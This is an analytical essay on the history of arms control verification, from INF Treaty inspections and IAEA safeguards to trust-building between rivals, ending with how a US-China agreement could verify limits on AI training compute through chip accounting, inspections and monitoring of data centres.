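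The promise of CargoScan may still have helped, because Washington always regarded it as critical to monitoring the plant and negotiators needed some way to tell the two similar missiles apart. Until it worked, the inspectors relied on tape measures and the right to have eight canisters opened each year. If the plant had shipped 100 missiles in a year and ten of them were disguised SS-20s, eight openings chosen at random would have had about a 58% chance of exposing at least one. A single disguised missile would have had a 92% chance of going undetected. The inspections were good enough to deter large-scale cheating, so both governments could begin with crude methods and add better ones later.

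### Why hidden sites take longer

Inspectors checking a list of declared sites can divide the work, and they know when they have finished. If the Americans had sent twice as many teams to the 129 sites, they could have finished in roughly half the time. Inspectors looking for an undeclared site do not know where to go or whether there is anything to find.

Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings large enough to hold a secret missile store, and one of them does. Inspectors allowed to visit 20 buildings a year, chosen at random, have a 0.2% chance of finding it each year and would need 250 years for an even chance. Doubling the number of visits cuts that to 125 years. But if satellite pictures or an informant narrow the search to 200 buildings, 20 visits a year give an even chance in five years. Information about where to look therefore helps far more than extra inspectors, at least until the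 list of suspected buildings is short.

The INF Treaty did not provide for such a search. Its short-notice inspections, 20 a year at first, covered only sites that a government had declared. Lajoie said in 1988 that inspectors could be more confident about the places they visited but could not go anywhere at any time. These limits became clear in 1990, when Washington learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. Moscow had handed them over before signing the treaty and not mentioned them. American inspectors had visited Soviet bases in two of those countries in the summer of 1988 and found the declared items in order.

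### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq showed the same weakness on a larger scale. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha to check the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers. They found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings the IAEA had been inspecting.

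The new inspections began in May 1991, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, after inspectors acting on a defector's tip photographed trucks carrying away the equipment. Inspectors seized documents on bomb design that September, and Iraq handed over many more after a senior official defected in 1995. The IAEA did not report having a coherent picture of the whole programme until 1997, six years after the inspections began, even though Iraq had lost a war and could not legally refuse an inspection. The finding did not convince everyone, since the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over a nuclear programme that no longer existed.

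South Africa's case went faster because its government wanted the inspectors to succeed. It had built six nuclear bombs and secretly dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. To check whether the inventory was complete, the inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, calculated how much weapons-grade uranium it could have produced, and compared the result with the declared amount.

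The inspectors did this for almost 17 months without being told about the bombs. President F. W. de Klerk revealed them to parliament in March 1993, and the IAEA then sent weapons specialists to examine the programme's former sites and remaining records. In September 1993 the IAEA reported no sign that the inventory was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme remained. The work took nearly two years, even though the programme was small, the records were good and the government let inspectors visit military sites. Two years is therefore probably close to the minimum for a check of this kind using the methods of the time.

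Cases like Iraq's matter most, because a state that wants a bomb has little reason to make it from material that inspectors are already counting. Australia's foreign ministry notes in its *Background papers on nuclear verification issues* that the major violations proved through treaty verification had all involved significant undeclared nuclear activities.

### The IAEA's broader conclusion

The IAEA's governing board responded in March 1995 by deciding that the agency should verify the "correctness and completeness" of states' declarations. In 1997 it approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to give inspectors the means to do so. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the protocol requires a state to declare activities that could help make nuclear weapons, even if they involve no nuclear material, and to let inspectors into places it has not declared. Governments took about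 six years after the discovery in Iraq to write the new rules, and each state could still decide whether to accept them.

If a state has accepted them and the IAEA finds no sign of diverted material or hidden activity, the agency can say that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It calls this the broader conclusion. Without it, the agency vouches only for the material the state has declared.

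The IAEA gets its evidence from three sources, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). States submit reports, such as itemised lists of the nuclear material at each plant. Inspectors take their own measurements and samples. The agency also gathers news reports, scientific papers, trade data and information that other states volunteer. Analysts compare all of this about once a year for each country. If a country declares no enrichment but its companies are buying centrifuge parts, the analysts will want to know why. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks, took nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

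Combining different kinds of evidence helps because a state would have to hide a secret programme from every method of detection. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a country has such a programme, and they have three independent methods, each with a 50% chance of detecting one. If one method finds nothing, the 10% falls to about 5%. If all three find nothing, it falls to about 1.4%. But if all three have the same blind spot, such as a site nobody has thought to look at, the second and third add almost nothing.

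The time from adopting the protocol to receiving the broader conclusion varies widely. Most of the table's starting dates are in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

| State | Protocol in force | First broader conclusion announced | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | December 1997 | 2000 | Under 3 years |
| Japan | December 1999 | 2004 | 4½ years |
| United Arab Emirates | December 2010 | 2023 | 12½ years |
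| Lesotho | April 2010 | 2024 | 14 years |
| Morocco | April 2011 | 2025 | 14 years |

The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) says that Japan has received the conclusion every year since 2004. Rasheed (2026) reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the Emirates has received it for the fourth time. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Lesotho has received it for the first time, and the IAEA reports the same for Morocco.

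The size of a country's nuclear industry does not explain these differences. Japan has one of the largest of any state without nuclear weapons and waited less than five years, while Lesotho has almost none and waited 14. Japan already had experienced regulators and decades of detailed records. For small countries like Lesotho, much of the wait is probably administrative. They may have only a few officials to fill in the forms and answer questions, and the IAEA probably attends first to the countries where a secret programme would matter most.

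A typical wait for the broader conclusion would be three to five years for early adopters with strong regulators and more than ten for many other states. These figures are too optimistic because they leave out the states that are still waiting. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the latest count as 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. The number with the conclusion has risen by only one since the report for 2023.

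States can also lose the IAEA's conclusion, which the agency has to renew every year. It has not been able to do so for Ukraine because the war keeps inspectors from some of the material Ukraine had declared. Ukraine did not cause this lapse. In Iran, the agency could not reach any conclusion for 2025 about the material previously declared at several facilities.

Political obstruction accounts for some of the longest delays. In 2011 the IAEA's board found that Syria had broken its obligations by secretly building what was very likely a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. Inspectors already had the instruments they needed, but Bashar al-Assad's government refused them the access they wanted. His government fell in December 2024. SANA's *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (2026) reports that the board closed the case in September 2026, after 15 years.

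### Argentina and Brazil

While the IAEA inspects states as an outside body, Argentina and Brazil learned to inspect each other. In the 1970s both had military governments and ambitious nuclear programmes, both had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each suspected the other might want a bomb. They were also quarrelling over dams on the Paraná river.

Argentina and Brazil settled their river dispute in 1979 and signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation the following year. The agreement led to little inspection, but scientists and officials from the two countries got to know each other. Before Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, its president told Brazil's president. Brazil did the same before its own announcement in 1987.

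Elected civilians replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The two presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy in November 1985 and set up a working group. Over the next three years they visited each other's most sensitive plants, starting with Sarney's trip to the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. A government could have shown one plant and hidden another, so the visits were weak evidence that neither country had undeclared plants. But they made it harder for the armed forces in either country to argue that such plants had to stay closed to the other country.

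Formal inspections followed quickly once the presidents wanted them. In November 1990 their successors agreed to set up a joint system for accounting for nuclear material. In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which began inspections in 1992. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA now inspects alongside ABACC under an agreement signed in December 1991 that entered into force in 1994.

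The process took about 12 years from the first nuclear agreement, but less than two years from the decision to build a joint system. The two countries spent most of the earlier years ending military rule and getting used to each other. Several conditions helped. Neither country had built a bomb, so neither had to give one up or reveal a design. Their programmes were of similar size, which made equal access a fair exchange. They had settled their main territorial quarrel, wanted closer trade, and both resented the nuclear powers that were pressing them to accept outside inspectors.

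Few of these conditions hold between the United States and China, but the Argentine-Brazilian case is still useful because the visits came first. Argentina and Brazil spent years visiting each other's facilities before they wrote the inspection rules, whereas American and Soviet leaders signed a treaty and then sent strangers to count missiles. The Argentine and Brazilian inspectors also came from nuclear industries whose staff already knew each other. Even so, the two countries have left the hardest part unfinished. Neither had adopted the Additional Protocol by the end of 2024, so the IAEA could not draw its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in either country remained in peaceful activities.

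### Comparing 31 agreements

A comparison of more than these few cases might show which kinds of agreement get strong inspections. *Trust but Quantify*, a 2026 paper by Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University, attempted one by scoring 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was.

The score combines six features. The researchers gave a weight of 2 to the number of verification methods and to the depth of inspectors' access. They gave 1.5 to whether inspections happen automatically and to how much of a weapon's life, from production to destruction, the inspections cover. The inspectors' independence and the agreement's provisions on national technical means got lower weights. Readers can change the weights in an online tool and see how the ranking shifts.

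| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.69 |
| New START (2010, expired in 2026) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there are large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention covers weapons that could kill millions but has no inspectors. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand thorough inspections because each had as much to check as the other. Agreements among many states tend to have weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons.

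That explanation fits the cases here, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The researchers produced them in a two-day event in April 2026 and chose the weights themselves, so the decimal places mean very little. None of the six features measures political conditions, so the explanation is an interpretation of the exceptions that was not tested against the data. The three highest-scoring treaties were also all between the same two rivals, so they are not independent examples.

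The score also describes what an agreement allows on paper. The INF Treaty gets full credit for factory-gate monitoring, even though its X-ray system did not work for the first 21 months. The Antarctic Treaty comes second to last in the table, yet it lets its main members send observers to any part of the continent at any time, a freedom that Lajoie's inspectors never had. The score also does not measure how long each system took to build or how likely its inspectors were to find an undeclared site.

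## Rapid gains and losses of trust

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty less than three years after Gorbachev took power. That was too little time for a distrustful government to learn to trust a new leader from routine compliance alone, but American views of the Soviet Union changed a great deal between 1985 and 1989, largely because Gorbachev made a few big concessions. Since then, the United States and Russia have lost nearly all the access to each other's forces that they gained in those years.

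### Concessions that a cheat would not make

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) based a theory of reassurance on costly signals, which a state planning to cheat would be unwilling to send. His main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) uses a simple version of his model. Two states deal with each other twice, first over a small issue and then over a large one. Each time, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate. The table gives the payoffs for the large issue, and the payoffs for the small issue are a fraction of these.

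| Outcome | Payoff to a trustworthy state | Payoff to an untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits its rival | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Its rival exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Both types lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only the untrustworthy type would rather exploit than cooperate. With these payoffs, a trustworthy state should cooperate on the large issue only if it is at least 50% confident that its rival is trustworthy too. Suppose each state starts out 20% confident. Neither will cooperate on the large issue unless the small issue first raises its confidence. The next table gives each type's expected total payoff over both rounds, assuming that a state that cooperates on the small issue convinces its rival that it is trustworthy.

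| Small issue as a share of the large one | Trustworthy state: cooperates / refuses | Untrustworthy state: cooperates / refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.00 / 0.20 | −0.20 / 0.40 |

In the middle row, a trustworthy state that cooperates has a 20% chance of meeting another trustworthy state, which brings 1 now and 2 later, and an 80% chance of losing 0.5. That averages 0.20, compared with 0.10 for refusing. An untrustworthy state does better by refusing, because pretending to be trustworthy would mean giving up an immediate gain and risking a loss. In the top row, an untrustworthy state loses so little by pretending that both types cooperate, and the observer learns nothing from seeing a state cooperate. In the bottom row, even a trustworthy state refuses because the risk is too great.

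Kydd argues that a suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other. With these payoffs and 20% initial trust, the step must be worth between 40% and 67% of the main agreement. If trust starts at 5%, the range shrinks to between 10% and 11%. A government that has to guess its rival's payoffs would be unlikely to choose a step within that range.

In the model, a concession of the right size removes all doubt, but real governments have to allow for exceptions. Suppose a trustworthy B has a 50% chance of making a certain concession and an untrustworthy B has a 5% chance. By Bayes' rule, the concession multiplies the odds A gives to B being trustworthy by 10, so A's confidence in B rises from 20% to 71%. If an untrustworthy B has a 30% chance of cheating each year and A has a 50% chance of catching it, A would need about 14 years without detecting any cheating to reach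 the same confidence.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Players knew whether they themselves were trustworthy, but knew only the odds that their partner was. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60% of cooperative moves came from trustworthy players, so a partner could learn little from such a move. When the first round was worth twice the second, the share was nearly 85%. After a cooperative move, players' stated confidence that their partner was trustworthy also rose more when the first-round stakes were higher.

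Cooperation fell well short of what the model predicts. Pairs of trustworthy players did best when the first stakes were intermediate, but even then they cooperated in the second round only a little over 40% of the time. The figure peaked at 54% among pairs who knew that each player had a two-thirds chance of being trustworthy. Some players earned less because they were too pessimistic. In one condition, opening with cooperation earned an average of $0.91 and opening with defection $0.65, yet many still defected. Students playing for a dollar are a poor proxy for defence ministers, but the results support the direction of Kydd's argument and suggest that real leaders may respond less strongly than the model predicts.

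### Osgood's plan and Kennedy's summer

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to start this process alone, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). A state announces a conciliatory step in advance, says that it is part of a deliberate policy and invites its rival to respond in some way. If the rival does, the state takes a bigger step next. According to Osgood's rules, quoted in the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the steps should come in different fields, such as science and trade, and the rival should not be able to predict the next one. The state should keep going for a considerable time even if the rival does not reciprocate.

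Osgood's advice on how large the steps should be conflicts with Kydd's. According to Matthew Bunn's summary in *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Osgood wanted each early step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state taking it. An untrustworthy state could also take such steps safely. Most of the evidence that a state is trustworthy must therefore come from its later, larger steps and from its willingness to continue without a reward.

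Psychologists tested the plan in the Prisoner's Dilemma, usually by having subjects play a programmed opponent they believed was a person. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds against one of four strategies. GRIT, which combined honest announcements with some retaliation, produced more cooperation than silent tit-for-tat, deceitful announcements or cooperating half the time. The advantage disappeared late in the game, when all four programmes cooperated every round. Because the tit-for-tat player could not send messages, the experiment cannot show how much of GRIT's advantage came from the announcements.

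In a later experiment, Lindskold's *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), 96 subjects moved before, after or at the same time as the programme. GRIT increased cooperation in all three cases, even when subjects moved second and could exploit a cooperative move they had already seen. This time the advantage lasted to the end. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (1981), Lindskold and Finch gave some of their 48 subjects a note promising cooperation if the subject cooperated first, and others a note promising it unconditionally. The unconditional promise worked better, especially in the last ten rounds.

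These results suggest that a clear, unconditional opening can break a deadlock between people who would both gain from cooperation. They are weaker evidence about rivals who might be dangerous, because the programme in the GRIT condition was always sincere and a subject who misjudged it lost only a few points. Subjects also had 30 attempts, which governments rarely get.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought John F. Kennedy had carried out something like Osgood's plan in 1963. In a speech on 10 June, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Deborah Welch Larson describes what followed in a chapter of *Declaratory Diplomacy* (Krepon, Drezin and Newbill, 1999). Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and within days Moscow stopped jamming Western radio after 15 years of almost continuous interference. On 2 July,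 Khrushchev accepted for the first time a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, 45 days after the speech.

Kennedy's speech probably gets too much credit. Before he gave it, Khrushchev had grudgingly agreed on 8 May to new talks and confirmed his acceptance on 8 June. The Cuban missile crisis had already frightened both men. Kennedy's pledge was also weak evidence of his sincerity because it risked little. His government could detect Soviet tests in the atmosphere without inspectors and resume its own if they took place. Khrushchev said that the words would mean little unless deeds followed. But the speech made it easier for both leaders to win support at home for an agreement, which may be why such a modest pledge had so much effect.

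It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said much later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

By autumn the exchange was losing momentum. Etzioni blamed rising public hopes, West German objections and the approaching American election year. He also noticed that the Soviet Union had begun to offer initiatives of its own, so Washington had to keep responding or spoil the mood. Some reciprocal steps continued under Lyndon Johnson, including cuts in military budgets, but in 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. Quick reciprocation had produced a treaty, but the wider improvement in relations did not last.

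### Gorbachev's concessions

Gorbachev made more such gestures than any Soviet leader since Khrushchev. The table lists the main ones alongside what American leaders said or did at about the same time.

| Date | Soviet act | American response |
|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | Announces a halt to nuclear tests, which lasts 18 months | Officials dismiss it as propaganda |
| November 1985 | Declares with Reagan that a nuclear war cannot be won | Officials attach little importance to the statement |
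| September 1986 | Accepts compulsory inspection at Stockholm | American officers inspect a Soviet exercise the next year |
| December 1987 | Signs the INF Treaty, giving up 1,846 missiles to America's 846 | The Senate approves it by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988 |
| May 1988 | Begins to withdraw from Afghanistan | Reagan says his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era |
| December 1988 | Announces a cut of 500,000 troops | The new Bush administration orders a policy review |

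American officials discounted the test moratorium, saying that the Soviet Union had hurried through a series of tests beforehand and did not need more for a while. A government that wanted only good publicity could have done the same, so by Kydd's standard the halt involved too little sacrifice to be convincing, at least at first. The sacrifice grew as American testing continued, but the administration's view hardly changed.

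The acceptance of inspectors was harder to fake, because a state with hidden forces at its bases would risk exposure by opening them. Inspectors could not rule out cheating at places they had no right to visit. Still, Soviet governments had refused such access for decades, calling it spying, and Gorbachev now allowed it while giving up more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

The troop cuts went further, because they reduced the threat directly. On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. About half the Soviet tanks in those countries would leave, as would equipment for crossing rivers in an attack. Larson calls the cuts the first evidence that the Soviet military had given up its offensive posture, and thinks the speech would have mattered much less without them. Gorbachev later wrote that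 people would believe him only if he acted on his intentions.

Khrushchev had also announced large troop cuts in the 1950s, but the United States could not confirm how many troops he had started with or how many he had cut. By 1988 Western governments had better satellites and some access on the ground. A government may learn little about a rival's intentions from routine monitoring, as in the earlier model, but monitoring is essential when a concession's value depends on the other side seeing it.

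The announcement did not persuade everyone. In January 1989 George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that the Cold War was not over. In May, after the review, Bush spoke of moving "beyond containment" but still asked Moscow to prove itself by its actions. The fall of the Berlin Wall that November, which Gorbachev did not try to stop by force, was more convincing. American leaders thus took three to four years to change their assessment, though Reagan changed his well before many others.

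### Explaining the speed of the change

In his later work, Wheeler argues that leaders who meet face to face can form a bond that lets them trust each other when their governments do not. Greiner goes further in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, arguing that the missiles would never have left Europe if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. The timing gives this some support. Reagan had softened his view of the Soviet Union before the troop cuts, while his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was still saying in January 1987 that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. Much of that personal trust was lost when Reagan left office.

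But the bond between Reagan and Gorbachev grew during the same years as Gorbachev's concessions, so their effects are hard to separate. By the time Reagan took back the phrase "evil empire", Gorbachev had accepted inspectors, agreed to give up the missiles and begun to leave Afghanistan. Reagan insisted on inspection throughout, so his liking for Gorbachev did not replace verification. Personal trust probably helped him notice and accept good evidence sooner than his advisers did.

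The costly-signals account doesn't easily explain the effect of the joint statement about nuclear war. The statement committed neither side to anything, and Reagan had been saying the same thing in speeches since 1983. Yet according to Larson, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, considered it the one real achievement of the Geneva summit. Soviet commanders had feared an American attack, and apparently found some reassurance in the statement.

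Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that Gorbachev retreated because the Soviet Union could no longer afford the rivalry or its isolation from the world economy. Their explanation fits the troop cuts well. Early in 1988 the Politburo learned that the budget deficit was worse than expected, and in July Gorbachev asked the General Staff to study reductions. The explanation fits the start of the policy change less well, because Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s and earlier leaders had responded by invading Afghanistan and resisting inspection.

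Economic weakness also makes a concession less informative. If A thinks that even an untrustworthy B would have had a 25% chance of making the cuts to save money, the cuts only double the odds that B is trustworthy, and A's confidence rises from 20% to 33% instead of to 71% as in the earlier example. But the tanks left central Europe whatever Gorbachev's motive was, so NATO could become safer before its trust increased.

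Charles Kupchan's *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010) describes a longer process in which one state makes a concession, both then practise restraint, their societies build closer ties, and finally they stop thinking of each other as enemies. Argentina and Brazil followed roughly this path over more than a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union made the early moves in about four years, too quickly for their societies to build deep ties. Kupchan's account cannot explain why American views changed so fast after 1985, but it suggests that the improvement was fragile because these ties were missing. Later quarrels over NATO and Ukraine could have ended it anyway.

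Costly signals seem to explain the American response best, and Soviet economic trouble explains much of why Gorbachev sent them. Neither explanation offers a reliable way Washington could have gotten them sooner. The change took only a few years because Gorbachev, unlike his predecessors, was willing to give up so much.

### How the treaties ended

The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and made its own accusations about American missile-defence launchers. Neither country had sent inspectors under the treaty for 13 years. When Russia displayed the missile's canister in January 2019, American diplomats stayed away because they could not tell from a canister how far the missile flew. The United States gave notice of withdrawal the next month, and the treaty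 ended on 2 August 2019.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. The United States complained that Russia was restricting flights near Georgia and over Kaliningrad, and left in November 2020. Russia accused the remaining members of being willing to share what they saw with the United States, and left in December 2021.

The United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, not because of cheating. They extended the treaty by five years in February 2021 but had still not restarted inspections when Russia invaded Ukraine a year later. In August 2022 Moscow barred American inspectors, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions put its own inspectors at a disadvantage. That November, the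 podcast episode *New New START or New Finish?* (Lewis and Stein, 2022) asked how inspections could work at all during a conventional war.

Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023 but said that Russia would respect the treaty's limits. The United States withheld its own data in response. American officials later reported that they could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. The loss of verification access preceded doubts about compliance and made them harder to resolve.

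New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. When the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

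In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that arms control talks should have started "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Putin, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated the 1985 statement about nuclear war, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). The statement reassured some Soviet officers when it was first made, but repeating it now does not restore limits or inspections.

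### What survives without inspections

Inspectors lose the right of entry as soon as a treaty ends, but its written rules can remain useful for decades. New START's negotiators, for example, reused definitions, forms and inspection procedures from the 1991 START treaty. START expired in December 2009, and inspections under New START began 16 months later, in April 2011, when most of the experienced people were still available. The current gap in inspections has already lasted more than six and a half years.

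Some data about a rival's arsenal go out of date faster than others. Missile silos do not move, and satellites can still count them, along with bombers and submarines. Satellites cannot detect how many warheads each missile carries, so New START inspectors checked this by choosing a missile and counting the covered objects on its front end. A state can add warheads to existing missiles without building anything a satellite would detect, so an old count is weak evidence of the present total. Inspectors last made such counts in March 2020, and the United States and Russia last exchanged full data in September 2022.

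It is harder to estimate how fast skills fade. If 15% of experienced inspectors retired or changed jobs each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone after a little over four years, and about a third of those working in March 2020 would remain today. The actual loss may be smaller, because the American agency that employs them also works on other agreements, including the ban on chemical weapons. Mock inspections can also preserve some skills, but they cannot give new inspectors experience of Russian bases or of the officers who would escort them.

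A state can lose its verification equipment faster than it loses the people who use it. The US Air Force had retired both of its Open Skies planes by mid-2021, about seven months after the United States left the treaty. To rejoin, Washington would have to equip another aircraft and have the other members certify its sensors. Radiation detectors are easier to store, but technicians have to keep them calibrated and the host country has to accept them again.

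A new US-Russian treaty would therefore start with good rules, an outdated warhead count and a shrinking group of people with verification experience. The count is probably the easiest problem to fix once both governments agree, since baseline inspections under the INF Treaty took only 60 days.

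## What verifying limits on AI would require and how long it would take

An AI agreement between the United States and China would start with far less, because neither government has a verified count of the other's AI chips, inspection rules it could reuse, or people who have inspected a data centre under a treaty. Proposals for such agreements depend on building all three. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of AI training. They made verification a key part of it because the parties would not trust each other.

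A simpler rule shows what inspectors would have to do. Suppose the two governments agree that developers must declare any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and let the other side monitor it. Training is the process of building a model from data, and inference is the later use of the finished model. A 2023 US executive order used the same threshold for reporting. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 2.9 million days to reach it, so 29,000 such chips would need about 100 days. The newest chips are faster, so fewer would be needed.

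### Four tasks for inspectors

Inspectors would have to find the chips, account for how their owners use them, confirm what each declared run did, and rule out hidden data centres.

Verification would start with compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, because anyone can copy data or a finished model but very few companies can make an advanced chip. In a June 2026 interview for the Center for Humane Technology, *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress estimated that Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips, that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of those, and that large American cloud companies use about 70%. A treaty could therefore reach most chips through a few firms. But China is building its own chip industry, so American inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

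Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to check what the chips are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre's operator keeps a register of the chips' work, which the other side checks. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run. A site with 50,000 chips has 5 million chip-days to explain over 100 days. If inspectors confirm 3 million of them, the other 2 million are too few for a run that needs 2.9 million. Checking a whole country is much harder. If it has five million chips, they supply 500 million chip-days over the same period, and inspectors would have to confirm more than 99.4% of them to rule out the same run.

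That figure assumes a developer could combine spare time from many sites, which slow connections would make difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. Text fits through a slow connection because each word takes up only a few bytes. Training across several groups requires sending changes to the model, and a trillion bytes of changes would take about 28 hours to send at 10 million bytes a second. Engineers could probably impose such limits with minor changes to existing equipment. But researchers are getting better at training models with little communication, so the limits might have to become stricter over time.

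Inspectors could check what a declared run did by repeating randomly chosen pieces of it on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the recorded work were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, that operators could solve this by recording a few details, such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. If the agreement also required safety tests, inspectors would need to confirm that the model tested was the model in use.

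None of these checks would reveal an undeclared data centre. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, the other guest in the interview, said that large data centres are currently easy to spot from space, partly because their owners have had little reason to hide them. A treaty would give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to hide them. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings, because several small sites can increasingly work together as one large one. Nuclear inspectors have found that confirming a country has declared everything is the slowest part of their work, and the same is likely to be true of AI.

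### Inspecting 20 million chips

Fist put the world's stock of AI chips at about 20 million and growing quickly. He said about 10,000 inspections a year would give 90% confidence that all of them were where they should be. He compared this with the IAEA's roughly 3,000 inspections a year, so by his figures even a purely manual system would be comparable in scale to the IAEA's.

The claim cannot be literally true, because inspectors would have to check 18 million of 20 million chips to have a 90% chance of noticing a single missing one. If each inspection checks one randomly chosen chip, 10,000 inspections give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip when about 4,600 are missing. This would still be useful, because 4,600 chips would need about 21 months to complete the forbidden run. If a government diverted 29,000 chips, enough to finish the run in 100 days, inspectors working at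 a steady rate would find a missing chip after 25 days on average.

The comparison with the IAEA also depends on what counts as an inspection, since the IAEA's are mostly site visits. If the 20 million chips were spread evenly over 1,000 data centres, inspectors could visit each one once a year and check ten chips, making 10,000 checks in 1,000 trips. They would still have a 90% chance of noticing 4,600 missing chips if the losses were spread across every site, and about a 93% chance if all the chips came from one. But a government that removed chips the day after a visit might have a year until the next one, more than enough time to finish the run, so inspectors would need to make some repeat visits at random.

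These odds also assume that inspectors choose which chips to check, arrive before anyone can fill the gaps with borrowed chips, and can tell one chip from another. Innocent gaps would also complicate inspections. If one chip in a thousand were away for repair or missing its paperwork, 10,000 checks a year would find about ten gaps even if everyone complied.

Remote checks could replace some of the visits. Nvidia has developed a method in which a server sends a message to a chip over the internet and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

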